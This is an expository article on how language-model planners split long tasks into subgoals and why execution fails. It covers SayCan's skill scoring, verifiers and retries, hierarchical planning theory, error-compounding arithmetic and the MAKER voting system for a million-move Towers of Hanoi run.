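# How language models break long tasks into subgoals, and where carrying out the steps fails

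## What it means for a language model to break a goal into subgoals

Goal decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller ones that a person or machine can carry out one at a time. Computer scientists have written programs that do this since the 1970s. In the 2020s they began to use large language models for it. These programs learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. Given a request in ordinary language, a model can write or choose a series of subgoals, also in ordinary language, for a robot, a web browser or a further call to the model to work through.

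The *goal* is the whole task as the user states it. A *subgoal* is an intermediate result, described in ordinary language, that should bring the goal closer, such as "find a sponge". The system works toward each subgoal through *primitive actions*, the smallest things it can do directly, such as a motor command, a mouse click, or a command typed into a terminal.

### A spilled drink in a kitchen

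In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave 101 requests to a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Their system, SayCan, has a language model pick each step from a list of skills the robot already has. In one request, the user has spilled a coke on the table and wants the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. Ahn and colleagues report on the project's website that the robot planned and executed eight steps for this request, which they show on video but don't list. In a reconstruction based on SayCan's other plans, the first four steps are to find the coke can, pick it up, drive to the trash can and let go of the coke can there. The last four are to find a sponge, pick it up, carry it to the user and set it down.

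The *planner* is the part of the system that produces this list. The robot can start moving before the planner finishes the list. SayCan chooses one step, has the robot perform it, adds that step to the text of the request and prompts the model for the next, until the model selects "done".

The *executor* turns one subgoal into primitive actions. For "pick up the coke can", it processes a series of camera images and moves the robot's arm in response. On this robot, the movements for picking up the can came from a learned policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Conventional motion-planning software handled putting the can down. The planner has no access to any of these movements and works only with the names of the skills.

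Suppose the can slips out of the gripper at step 2. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) points out that SayCan chose its steps on the assumption that each would succeed, and had no explicit way to try again. The paper adds a *verifier*, which judges whether the robot has achieved a subgoal. In the kitchen, the verifier was an image classifier that sent its result to the planner in words. A verifier can miss a success, in which case the robot repeats a step it has already done. It can also report a success that did not happen, in which case the plan continues and the robot carries an empty gripper to the trash can.

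When the system accurately reports that a subgoal failed, it can retry the same subgoal, but this doesn't help if the can has rolled out of reach. *Replanning* means changing the remaining subgoals after seeing what happened. In a tabletop test by Huang and colleagues, a robot had to put two blocks in a bowl, and one block was deliberately too heavy to lift. After the planner received a hint about the weight, its next subgoal was to find a lighter block. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) distinguishes local replanning, which keeps the finished part of the plan and continues from the last subgoal that worked, from global replanning, which discards the plan and writes a new one.

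A language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless something puts it back into the model's input, so all of this depends on a record. SayCan's record is the list of steps so far. The later kitchen system adds success reports, lists of visible objects and remarks from people. The record of a kitchen errand fits into a single prompt, but a software project may run over many sessions, so its record has to be stored outside the model. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes plan files and status logs that hold milestones, acceptance criteria and recovery rules, which a new session can load to continue the work. The software that maintains this record and supplies the model with tools, prompts and control flow is called the *harness*. Some harnesses pass a subgoal to a *sub-agent*, a separate model session with its own context.

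Systems without robots have the same parts. Aghzal and colleagues studied programs that operate websites and write a plan as P = [g₁, …, gₙ], where each gᵢ is a subgoal. The executor carries out each gᵢ with clicks and keystrokes that leave the page in some state s′. A perfect verifier then checks the result with a function Φ, where Φ(gᵢ, s′) = 1 exactly when the intended effects of gᵢ hold in s′. In practice, a second call to a language model estimates Φ from the page and the recent actions, and the estimate can be wrong.

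### Right steps, finished steps and the finished goal

Suppose the user ends up without a sponge. The plan may have left the sponge out, the robot may have dropped it, or every step may have gone as written without producing what the user asked for. A single success rate combines these cases, and much of the confusion about how well language models plan comes from treating it as a measure of only one.

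People can judge whether a plan's subgoals are right before any step is carried out. Ahn and colleagues showed each plan to three raters and counted it as correct if two agreed that it could achieve the request. Fetching the sponge and dealing with the can were acceptable in either order. Aghzal and colleagues instead compared model-written plans with plans derived from expert annotations. This measures how closely a plan resembles one good answer, so a plan that works can still score badly.

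The executor can fail to carry out subgoals even when the plan is correct. In the kitchen results, the planner chose a correct sequence for 11 of the 15 longest requests, and the robot completed 7. Experimenters can test the executor separately by supplying a correct plan, called a *given plan*, which rules out planning errors as a cause of failure.

Completing every subgoal in a plan does not guarantee that the goal is achieved. Most of SayCan's failures on the long requests came from the model choosing "done" too early, for example after bringing one object of two. Every step the robot attempted could have succeeded, so a verifier that checked only the steps would have found nothing wrong. Loosely worded subgoals cause a similar problem. A robot that sets the coke can on the floor beside the trash can has completed the subgoal "put down the coke can", but the can is not in the trash. A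 robot can also undo a subgoal it has completed. Huang and colleagues note that a robot stacking blocks may knock over its own unfinished tower, so one version of their system gave the planner a running description of which conditions currently held instead of a list of completed steps.

Aghzal and colleagues measured both quantities on 104 web tasks. When given plans, the executor completed every subgoal in 38.5% of them, and the overall task success rate was 36.4%. These similar figures suggest that on short web tasks, finishing a good plan is nearly the same as reaching the goal. The evidence is weak, because the same small model, gpt-5-nano, both carried out the tasks and judged the results, with manual checks on a subset of its verdicts, and because two similar averages don't show that the same tasks passed both tests.

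### Two ways to measure length

Decomposition should matter most on long tasks, so it matters how length is measured. The older method is to count steps. Ahn and colleagues do this, reporting eight steps for the spilled coke task and sixteen for the longest demonstration on their website. *Step accuracy* is the probability that the system carries out one step correctly, and the *step horizon* is the number of steps it completes without failing, at a stated success rate.

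A step has no fixed size, however. In a study by Aghzal and colleagues, human-derived plans for a set of web tasks averaged 3.04 subgoals, while plans that a model wrote in plain language for the same tasks averaged 5.51. The executor took an average of 7.08 actions with the human-derived plans and 11.94 with the model's plans. A system can therefore appear to manage longer tasks by dividing the work into smaller steps or by taking unnecessary actions.

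The other measure is human working time. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports its results this way. The measure does not depend on how the system divides the task or how fast it runs. Its weakness is that hours of human work can differ greatly in content. An hour of data entry may be hundreds of nearly identical steps, while an hour spent on a software fault may depend on one good guess about the cause. There is no general way to convert steps into hours, so a gain on one measure does not translate directly into a gain on the other.

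Both horizons need a success rate attached, and the usual choice is 50%. That figure marks the length at which failure is as likely as success, which is useful for comparing systems and a poor guide to what anyone could safely delegate. A simple model gives a sense of the difference. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing repairs an error, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ, and the step horizon at success rate s is

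n = ln s / ln p, rounded down to a whole step.

With p = 0.99, the horizon is 68 steps at a 50% success rate, 10 steps at 90%, and a single step at 99%. Before rounding, the 50% horizon is about 6.6 times the 90% horizon for any value of p. Real steps vary in difficulty and real systems do repair errors, so these numbers illustrate the gap but can't be used to predict how a particular system will perform. A 50% success rate is also ambiguous. The system may fail at every task half the time, in which case repeated attempts and a good verifier would help a great deal, or it may always complete half the tasks and never the others, in which case they would not help.

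### Hierarchies before language models

Programs that plan with subgoals are much older than language models. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces one tradition to NOAH, a planner that appeared in 1975. In a *hierarchical task network*, a human author describes two kinds of task. Primitive tasks have preconditions and effects, and the machine can perform them directly. For compound tasks, which it cannot perform directly, the author writes *methods*, which *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes as predefined decompositions into subtasks. Formally, a method pairs a compound task with a network of tasks that can replace it, along with constraints such as their order. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain. The resulting sequence is a solution if the machine can execute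 it from the starting state.

Such a planner would receive the spilled-coke request as two compound tasks, "dispose of the can" and "fetch a cleaning item". One method would expand the first into four steps: find the can, pick it up, go to the trash can and put it down. Another would expand the second into four more. The planner could produce all eight steps quickly and without error, but only if somebody had already written both methods and recorded that a sponge is a cleaning item. Otherwise it could not produce a plan for the request.

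Writing all this down takes a long time. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this a standing problem of the approach and mentions attempts to learn the methods from recordings of experts, though the recordings often need annotation too. SHOP, a planner from the late 1990s, was fast even on complex problems when it was given knowledge that came close to being an algorithm for the answer. According to Georgievski and Aiello, the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP in 2000 because faulty domain knowledge had led it to plans that did not solve the problems, and a dispute followed over whether supplying such knowledge counted as cheating. It is similarly unclear how much of a plan to credit to a language model when its prompt contains worked examples.

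A second tradition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Its counterpart to a subgoal is an *option*. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the idea to Sutton and colleagues and defines an option as a policy together with a function that gives the probability of stopping. The policy can choose primitive actions or other options. For example, a robot with an option for opening doors decides once to use it, and the option's policy then selects the individual movements.

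A program can in principle discover options without a human writing them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to do this and describes how a good hierarchy speeds up exploration, makes it easier to see which decision caused a result, and lets a program reuse skills on new tasks. A good hierarchy also helps planning, because a model that predicts the outcome of a whole skill needs fewer predictions to cover a long stretch of time, and so accumulates less error.

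These gains depend on how well the hierarchy fits the problem. Primitive actions can always express the best possible behaviour, but a fixed set of options may exclude it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which the ready-made skill for opening doors cannot produce. A badly matched hierarchy can make learning slower than having none. Discovering a hierarchy also takes computation and experience, so it is worthwhile only if the hierarchy later saves at least as much. Klissarov and colleagues consider it still unclear what makes a structure good.

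### Subgoals inherited from human text

Human language seems to supply a language model with a ready-made hierarchy of goals, which nobody had to design and the model did not have to discover by acting. Recipes, manuals and repair guides contain many named intermediate results, along with the circumstances and order in which people pursue them. A model that has learned to predict such text has in some sense absorbed that hierarchy.

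Ahn and colleagues removed all worked examples from SayCan's prompt and tried 50 instructions in a text-only simulation. The model still chose the right skills for about half of them (the paper gives both 52% and 54%). When a plan also had to end with "done" at the right moment, the figure fell to 10%. A single example raised it to 64%, and the full set of 17 raised it to 88%. The model could therefore divide some errands into steps without examples, but it mostly relied on them to stop at the right point.

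The test overstates the model's ability in two respects. Engineers had already named the skills that made up the lower layer of the hierarchy, so the model only had to choose among them. The simulation also gave it signals about which skills were feasible, and these were generated to be consistent with a known correct solution, though with distractors mixed in. The coke request is even weaker evidence, because the full prompt contains an eight-step example in which the robot throws away a drink can and fetches another drink. Also, what a model learns from text suits people. An unconstrained language model asked for help with a spill may recommend a vacuum cleaner, which is sensible advice for a person but useless to a robot that cannot operate one.

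The claim matters to the debate about AI risk, where some people argue that a planner with limited computing power cannot pursue distant goals, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step and soon exceeds what the planner could examine. If they are right, scenarios in which an AI system works steadily towards a distant goal of its own are much less convincing. One proposed way round the limit is for the planner to use human concepts. A planner that already has names for the stages on the way to a distant goal needs to search only the short stretch to the next stage, and people have named the stages of many long undertakings, from founding a company to writing an operating system.

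That proposal can be tested. For it to hold, the planner's stages must not only be plausible but also suit the system's own abilities, be reachable by an executor, and together achieve the goal. The proposal seems weakest for goals that nobody has pursued before, where human text has no names for the intermediate steps.

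## What splitting a goal changes: search, errors and retries

Splitting a distant goal into subgoals can make it feasible for a planner with limited computing power, because there are fewer action sequences to search. Suppose a task takes 60 steps, with 10 possible actions at each step. That makes 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, far more than any computer could examine. If six subgoals divide the task into stretches of ten steps, and the planner picks each subgoal from a list of 100 phrases, there are 100⁶, or 10¹², top-level plans. Once the planner has chosen one, the executor runs six separate searches of 10¹⁰ sequences each, or 6 × 10¹⁰ in all. The total is about 10¹² candidates, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

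Subgoals reduce the search because the system can search each part separately, so the numbers of possible paths through the parts add up rather than multiply. In a sixty-step task without subgoals, the system has to consider every way of taking the first ten steps combined with every way of taking the other fifty. A subgoal at step ten lets it find one way of getting there, keep it, and then search only the remaining fifty steps.

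A language model can cut the top level much further, because it does not rate the 100 phrases as equally likely. If a workable phrase is among its three highest-ranked ones at each of the six points, a system that tries only those has 3⁶ = 729 plans to consider. This gives a numerical example of the proposal that human concepts make distant goals reachable, since text supplies both the names of the stages and a rough ranking of them. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle with predicted intermediate states instead of phrases. Its system predicts these states from an instruction and searches only ten steps ahead. Its largest gains over planners that aim at an image of the finished task came on long navigation routes.

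### The condition behind the saving

The count holds only if the executor can carry out the chosen top-level plan and its solution to one subgoal does not block the next. If most top-level plans are unworkable, the system may have to repeat the low-level searches for each one. In the worst case, that means 10¹² × 6 × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²² sequences, which is still far fewer than 10⁶⁰ but about sixty billion times the original estimate.

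Researchers working on hierarchical planners identified this condition around 1990. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that a hierarchy can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but states that the proof's assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. Bacchus and Yang (1991) named the central assumption in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can fill in the details of every abstract solution without changing the abstract plan.

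*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, by Bacchus and Yang, illustrates the property with a robot and two rooms joined by a door. The abstract level ignores whether the door is open, so the abstract plan for reaching the second room is one action, going through the door. The detailed level takes into account that the door is closed, so the planner inserts "open the door" before that action. This always works because the robot can open the door from either side.

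In a variant of this example, the door is locked, there is no key, and a corridor also leads to the second room. The plan to go through the door still looks correct at the abstract level, and it is shorter than the corridor route, but no extra actions will complete it. The failure appears only when the planner tries to fill in the details, and it then has to return to the abstract level for another plan. A language model that writes "go to the next room through the door" from general knowledge of buildings faces the same problem.

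Subgoals that are each achievable alone can also interfere with each other. Suppose that in the spilled-coke errand the sponge is in a low cupboard, and the robot disposes of the coke can by dragging the trash can in front of that cupboard. This completes the first half of the errand but blocks the second. To avoid this, a planner has to search the two stretches together. In the 60-step example, that means searching 10²⁰ sequences instead of 2 × 10¹⁰, and if all six stretches interact, the number is 10⁶⁰ again. In general, with b choices per step and k steps per stretch, a planner has to search about j × bᵏ sequences for j independent stretches and can have to search bʲᵏ for j interacting ones.

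Bacchus and Yang also analyzed the case where the property holds only some of the time. They model the search as a tree where each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and the planner can refine any given plan with probability r. When r is 1, the planner never backtracks. When r is below 1/B, the search also takes little work, because nearly every bad plan fails within a level or two. Between those values, the work grows by a factor of roughly (rB)ⁿ⁻¹ for a hierarchy of n levels. With ten refinements per plan, three levels and r at one half, that factor is 25. Search is hardest when many abstract plans are bad and the planner has to do a lot of work to discover that they are.

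The model explained why, in earlier experiments with two planners, ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, a hierarchy made search faster only where most abstract plans were refinable, and sometimes made it slower elsewhere. For a given set of refinement probabilities, hierarchies usually do better when refinement is more likely to succeed at lower levels, because the planner wastes less effort on plans that fail late in refinement. For subgoals written in words, this suggests settling the doubtful ones first, such as checking whether the door is locked.

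These formulas describe programs that search systematically. A language model doesn't enumerate refinements this way, so the multipliers don't apply to it. The dependence on refinable plans still applies, because it comes from the task and the subgoals, not the search method.

### Subgoals that have to be undone

Some tasks are hard to divide into stages even when every stage is reachable. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if a solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. For Rubik's Cube, subgoals such as putting each small cube in its place are not serializable. Every published method that Korf knew of disturbs pieces already in place to position the rest.

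Korf tested how badly this misleads a solver that measures progress by completed subgoals. He computed the distance to the solution from each of the 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. He compared those distances with four plausible measures of progress, including the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation. None had any positive correlation with closeness to the solution. States that looked nearly solved were slightly further from the solution than average.

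A useful subgoal has to lead in the right direction and be recognisable with a reasonable amount of computation and memory. One can always name subgoals that never need undoing, such as "reach a state one move closer to the solution", but Korf objects that nobody can tell whether a state meets that description without an exhaustive search or an enormous table.

Changing the subgoals sometimes removes the difficulty. Suppose a robot has to stack block A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. If it starts by putting A on B, it must take A off again before it can move B. Korf points out that this doesn't happen if the subgoals also include putting C on the table and the robot works from the bottom up. For the cube, he used fixed sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces but put them back by the end, with one more piece in place. A verifier run halfway through such a sequence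 would register lost progress, so each subgoal has to end at a point where earlier work is intact.

A planner that writes its own subgoals has more freedom than one restricted to a list, but it also has to detect how the subgoals interact. Text about familiar tasks often contains a workable order because people have already learned from getting the order wrong. For a new task, the planner has no such text to use.

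### Errors multiply however the steps are grouped

Finding a plan and carrying it out are separate problems, and splitting a goal does not by itself improve execution. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and errors are never repaired, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. The step horizon, meaning the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, is then ln s / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula, although its measurements show that step accuracy changes over a long run.

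At 99% accuracy per step, the 60-step task succeeds about 55% of the time. Splitting it into six stretches of ten steps doesn't change this. Each stretch succeeds 90.4% of the time, so all six succeed with probability 0.904⁶, which is again about 55% because the calculation multiplies the same sixty numbers in groups. If passing work from one stretch to the next can also fail, five handovers at 99% each lower the success rate to 52%.

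Decomposition can still help by raising p, for instance by giving the model less text to keep track of in each call. When p is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the 50% horizon. In this range ln p is nearly equal to −(1 − p), so the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% give horizons of 68, 138 and 276 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that single-step tests can make progress appear to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling.

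### What a check at each boundary adds

The other benefit of splitting is that the system can check each subgoal and retry it if it failed. Suppose a plan has 20 subgoals and the executor achieves each one 95% of the time. Without checking, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With a perfect verifier and one retry allowed per subgoal, a subgoal fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95%, and the system repeats only one subgoal on average.

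Suppose instead that the verifier can inspect only the finished result. One complete rerun then raises the success rate from 36% to 59%, and it takes up to seven complete runs to reach 95%. The executor and the verifier are the same in both cases, so the gain comes from catching errors partway through and repairing them without rerunning the whole task.

This gain depends heavily on the verifier. Suppose it passes 40% of failures as successes but never rejects a real success. A subgoal now succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.95, or it fails, the verifier notices, and the second attempt works, which adds 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.0285. The total is 0.9785 per subgoal, and 65% over twenty. More retries barely help. If a is the executor's success rate and f is the share of failures that the verifier passes, unlimited retries give a success rate per subgoal of

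a / (a + f(1 − a)).

With these numbers that is 0.979 per step, or 66% over the whole plan. Almost all the remaining failures are errors the verifier accepted, so more retries won't fix them. With these figures, improving the verifier would help more than allowing more attempts. The 40% is only an illustration, and the rate at which real verifiers make such mistakes has to be measured.

The calculation assumes that failures on different subgoals are unrelated, and that the verifier's mistakes are too. It also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, whatever made the first one fail. If a can has rolled under a cabinet, however, the robot will fail in the same way every time. If every failure were like this, retrying would add nothing and the success rate would stay at 36%. If half of them were, a perfect verifier and one retry would give 59%, well short of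 95%. Finally, the calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves things as they were. A program can usually ensure this by restoring an earlier version of a file, but a robot that has broken a glass cannot undo the damage.

### A million moves without an error

Where no verifier exists, a system can ask for the same answer several times and compare the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) applied this method at an extreme scale to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg available, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Earlier tests had asked a model to write out the entire list of moves, and success rates fell from high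 to zero beyond five or six disks.

The MAKER system gives every move to a separate model call. Each call receives the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and a description of the strategy. It returns one move and the resulting arrangement, both of which go into the next prompt. No call receives the full history of moves, so the input stays about the same length throughout.

At each step MAKER collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. In the simplest case there are two candidates, a correct one that each vote favours with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. The chance that the correct answer wins follows from a short argument. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins, and call the number of wrong votes in it w. The sequence contains w + k correct votes, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Reverse every vote, and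 the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the overall odds of a correct result are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and

P(correct) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If P is this probability, the chance of getting all N steps right is P to the power N. Each vote moves the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, and voting stops at a lead of k or −k, so the average number of votes per step is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1). When P is close to 1, this is about k/(2p − 1). The table shows the results for 20 disks if the model gets each answer right 99% of the time.

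| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Average votes per step | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more model calls and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Each extra vote divides the error rate per step by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, N, and the total number of model calls grows in proportion to N ln N.

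This error correction works only because the steps are small. If one call produced m moves, two answers would agree only when all m moves matched, and the chance of a fully correct answer would fall to pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues show that reaching a given reliability would then cost about 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as much. At 99% accuracy per move and the same k, calls of 100 moves would make the task about 2.7 times as expensive, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times. Splitting the task does not change pⁿ by itself, but here it makes the error correction affordable.

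For the full run they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, after measuring the error rates of several models on sampled steps. They used k = 3 and aimed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error. By the formula above, that requires an error rate below roughly 0.4% per answer, and about 0.1% of the model's shorter answers were wrong. The run completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

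The formula treats votes as independent, but a model that misreads a particular arrangement may misread it every time. When the model ran twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times, which is good evidence that most errors were not shared. MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Answers past about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired faulty formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these shared errors.

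One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2. Both answers made the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting arrangements, so they counted as separate candidates and split the vote for that move. The correct answer eventually won. If the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, voting would have made the outcome worse. When the correct answer comes up 40% of the time against a single alternative, voting until one answer leads by four selects the correct one only 16% of the time. One such step among a million is enough to ruin the run. On a simpler task, Sinha and colleagues also found that combining several outputs from a model did not match the gains from using a larger model.

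### Who supplied the decomposition

The researchers defined each step as one move and supplied the rule for choosing it. Every prompt contained a standard procedure for an even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the procedure moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. In each call, the model had to read three lists, apply this rule and copy out the new arrangement correctly.

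The rule leaves exactly one correct move at every point, so the model never had to search for a move or reconsider one. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence about errors but none about whether a language model can find a workable set of subgoals for a long task. Meyerson and colleagues separate "insight", meaning the ideas and plans for solving a problem, from execution, and say they set out to test only execution. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but defend supplying the rule by noting that models asked for a strategy most often suggest the same one, so it was probably within the model's knowledge. Even so, recalling a famous algorithm is much easier than devising a method for a problem that doesn't have one.

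The puzzle has other convenient features that most long tasks lack. Its complete state fits in a few lines of text, whereas a software project may depend on thousands of files and on what its users want. Correct answers to the puzzle are also identical, so a program can count votes by exact comparison. This would seldom work for software repairs, because the same fault can be fixed in different ways, and a system that votes on repairs needs some way to judge whether they are equivalent. The paper suggests that another model call could do this, but that call would also make mistakes, as the imperfect verifier did above. Finally, the researchers knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before the full run.

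In a small additional experiment, the model did some of the decomposition itself while multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system then applied the same procedure to each part, down to a fixed depth. With more votes, the success rate rose to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones, higher than with a single call. The paper presents these results as preliminary. They show that a model can produce a usable decomposition when the problem is well known and each part is a smaller problem of the same kind.

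If a task has no ready-made method, the system still has to search for one. It can vote on proposed plans as it votes on moves, but the vote selects the plan the model produces most often. In the locked-door example, that could easily be the short route through the door, and requiring a larger lead would only make the system more certain to choose it. Finding out whether a plan is refinable requires trying the details or knowing them in advance. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no decomposition into such small steps, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

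## Choosing each step from a list of robot skills

A language model can write a sensible plan that a particular robot cannot carry out. Before the robot commits to each subgoal, SayCan (2022) uses a second function to estimate whether the robot could achieve it from its current position. Researchers have since moved away from a fixed list of skills, but the later designs are easiest to understand as changes to SayCan.

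### The selection rule

For every skill on its list, SayCan multiplies two numbers. The first, p(ℓ | i), comes from the language model. It stands for the probability that the skill's description ℓ, such as "pick up the sponge", is the right next step for the instruction i. The second, p(c | s, ℓ), comes from a *value function* and stands for the probability that the robot will complete the skill if it starts now, in state s. The system then chooses the skill with the largest value of

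p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i).

Ahn and colleagues justify the product by assuming that a skill that succeeds advances the task with probability p(ℓ | i), and that a skill that fails never does. The chance that attempting the skill advances the task is then p(ℓ | i) multiplied by the skill's chance of success. Both assumptions are approximations. A failed grasp can make matters worse by knocking the can off the table, and the language model supplies the probability that a phrase comes next in the text, which is only a stand-in for how useful the step would be.

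The value function comes from reinforcement learning. In training, the program receives a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, so the reward it learns to expect from a given camera image is an estimate of the chance of success. In the main kitchen tests, only the "pick up" skills used a learned value function. The researchers rescaled its output so that raw values of 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For "go to" and "find", the score depended on distance, because the robot already had the objects' locations. "Put down" always scored 1, and "done" always scored 0.1. The learned estimate was also for a slightly different policy from the one that moved the arm. It described the policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the arm used one that had learned by imitating human demonstrations, which worked better.

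The full procedure has these steps:

1. The system takes in the instruction i, the robot's starting state s₀ and the list of skills with their descriptions. It sets a step counter n to 0.
2. If the last skill it chose was "done", it stops. Otherwise it clears the scores left over from the previous step.
3. The language model scores the first description on the list, given the instruction and the descriptions of all the steps so far.
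4. The value function scores the same skill, given the current state sₙ, which includes the camera image.
5. The system multiplies the two scores and stores the product. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other skill on the list.
6. It chooses the skill with the largest product.
7. The robot carries out that skill, which changes the state to sₙ₊₁.
8. The system adds 1 to n and returns to step 2.

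An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the multiplication. Suppose someone asks for something to clean with, and the sponge is on a counter across the room from the robot.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| go to the trash can | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The language model's scores alone would make the robot try to pick up the sponge, which it can't reach yet. The product of the two scores is highest for finding the sponge, so the robot does that first. Once the robot stands beside the sponge, the scores might be 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for picking it up and 0.03 × 0.95, about 0.03, for going to the trash can. A separate rule stops the robot from finding the sponge again, because it has just done so. The language model's scores don't have to add up to 1, since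 the model also gives some probability to text that names no skill.

The loop accounts for the robot's position but not for failed skills. After a failed grasp, "put down the can" still has a value of 1. The value function also rates only the next skill. In the locked-door example, it could rule out going through the door only after the robot had made the trip to it.

### Scoring a list and writing freely

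To generate text, a system picks one of the model's likely next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. The result can be any sentence, including advice to use a vacuum cleaner that the robot can't operate. A system scores a skill's description by supplying the words itself and multiplying the probabilities that the model gives them. Because the descriptions come from the robot's list of skills, the model can't name a skill that the robot lacks. Scoring also produces a number for every option, which SayCan needs to combine the language model with the value function.

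The model has to score every skill on the list at each step, and it can never choose a step that isn't on the list, even a good one. The scores are also sensitive to wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled skill name, or "a" in place of "an", could cause problems, and that a prompt whose examples were all about apples distorted the scores for apples.

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) instead had GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, write each step as free text for a simulated household called VirtualHome. A smaller language model converted that step, and each of the 47,522 actions the simulator allowed, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system replaced GPT-3's step with the closest allowed action and added that action to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote the next step, so that later steps built on allowed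 actions. If no allowed action was close enough, the plan ended there.

The study measured whether plans for 88 household tasks were executable and correct. A plan was executable if the simulator recognised every action and the actions came in a possible order, such as opening the fridge before taking milk out. To measure correctness, ten people per task judged whether the plan would accomplish it. With GPT-3's own wording, people judged 78% of plans correct, but only 8% were executable. Replacing the steps raised the executable share to 73% and lowered the correct share to 66%.

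Some of that drop came from poor matches. The system handled compound steps badly, such as brushing teeth "with toothbrush and toothpaste", because no single allowed action covers them. The simulator's limited vocabulary probably accounts for some of the drop too, since people who wrote plans using only the allowed actions scored just 70%. The planner also received no observations of the room it was planning for, and the study evaluated only the plans, assuming that a controller could perform every action.

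### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with a real robot carrying out the steps. They ran the 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had also learned its skills, and in the office kitchen that the mock one copied.

| Kind of instruction | Number | Mock: plan correct | Mock: carried out | Real: plan correct | Real: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
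| Vague noun ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Vague verb ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Depends on the robot's situation | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Written by the public or office staff | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
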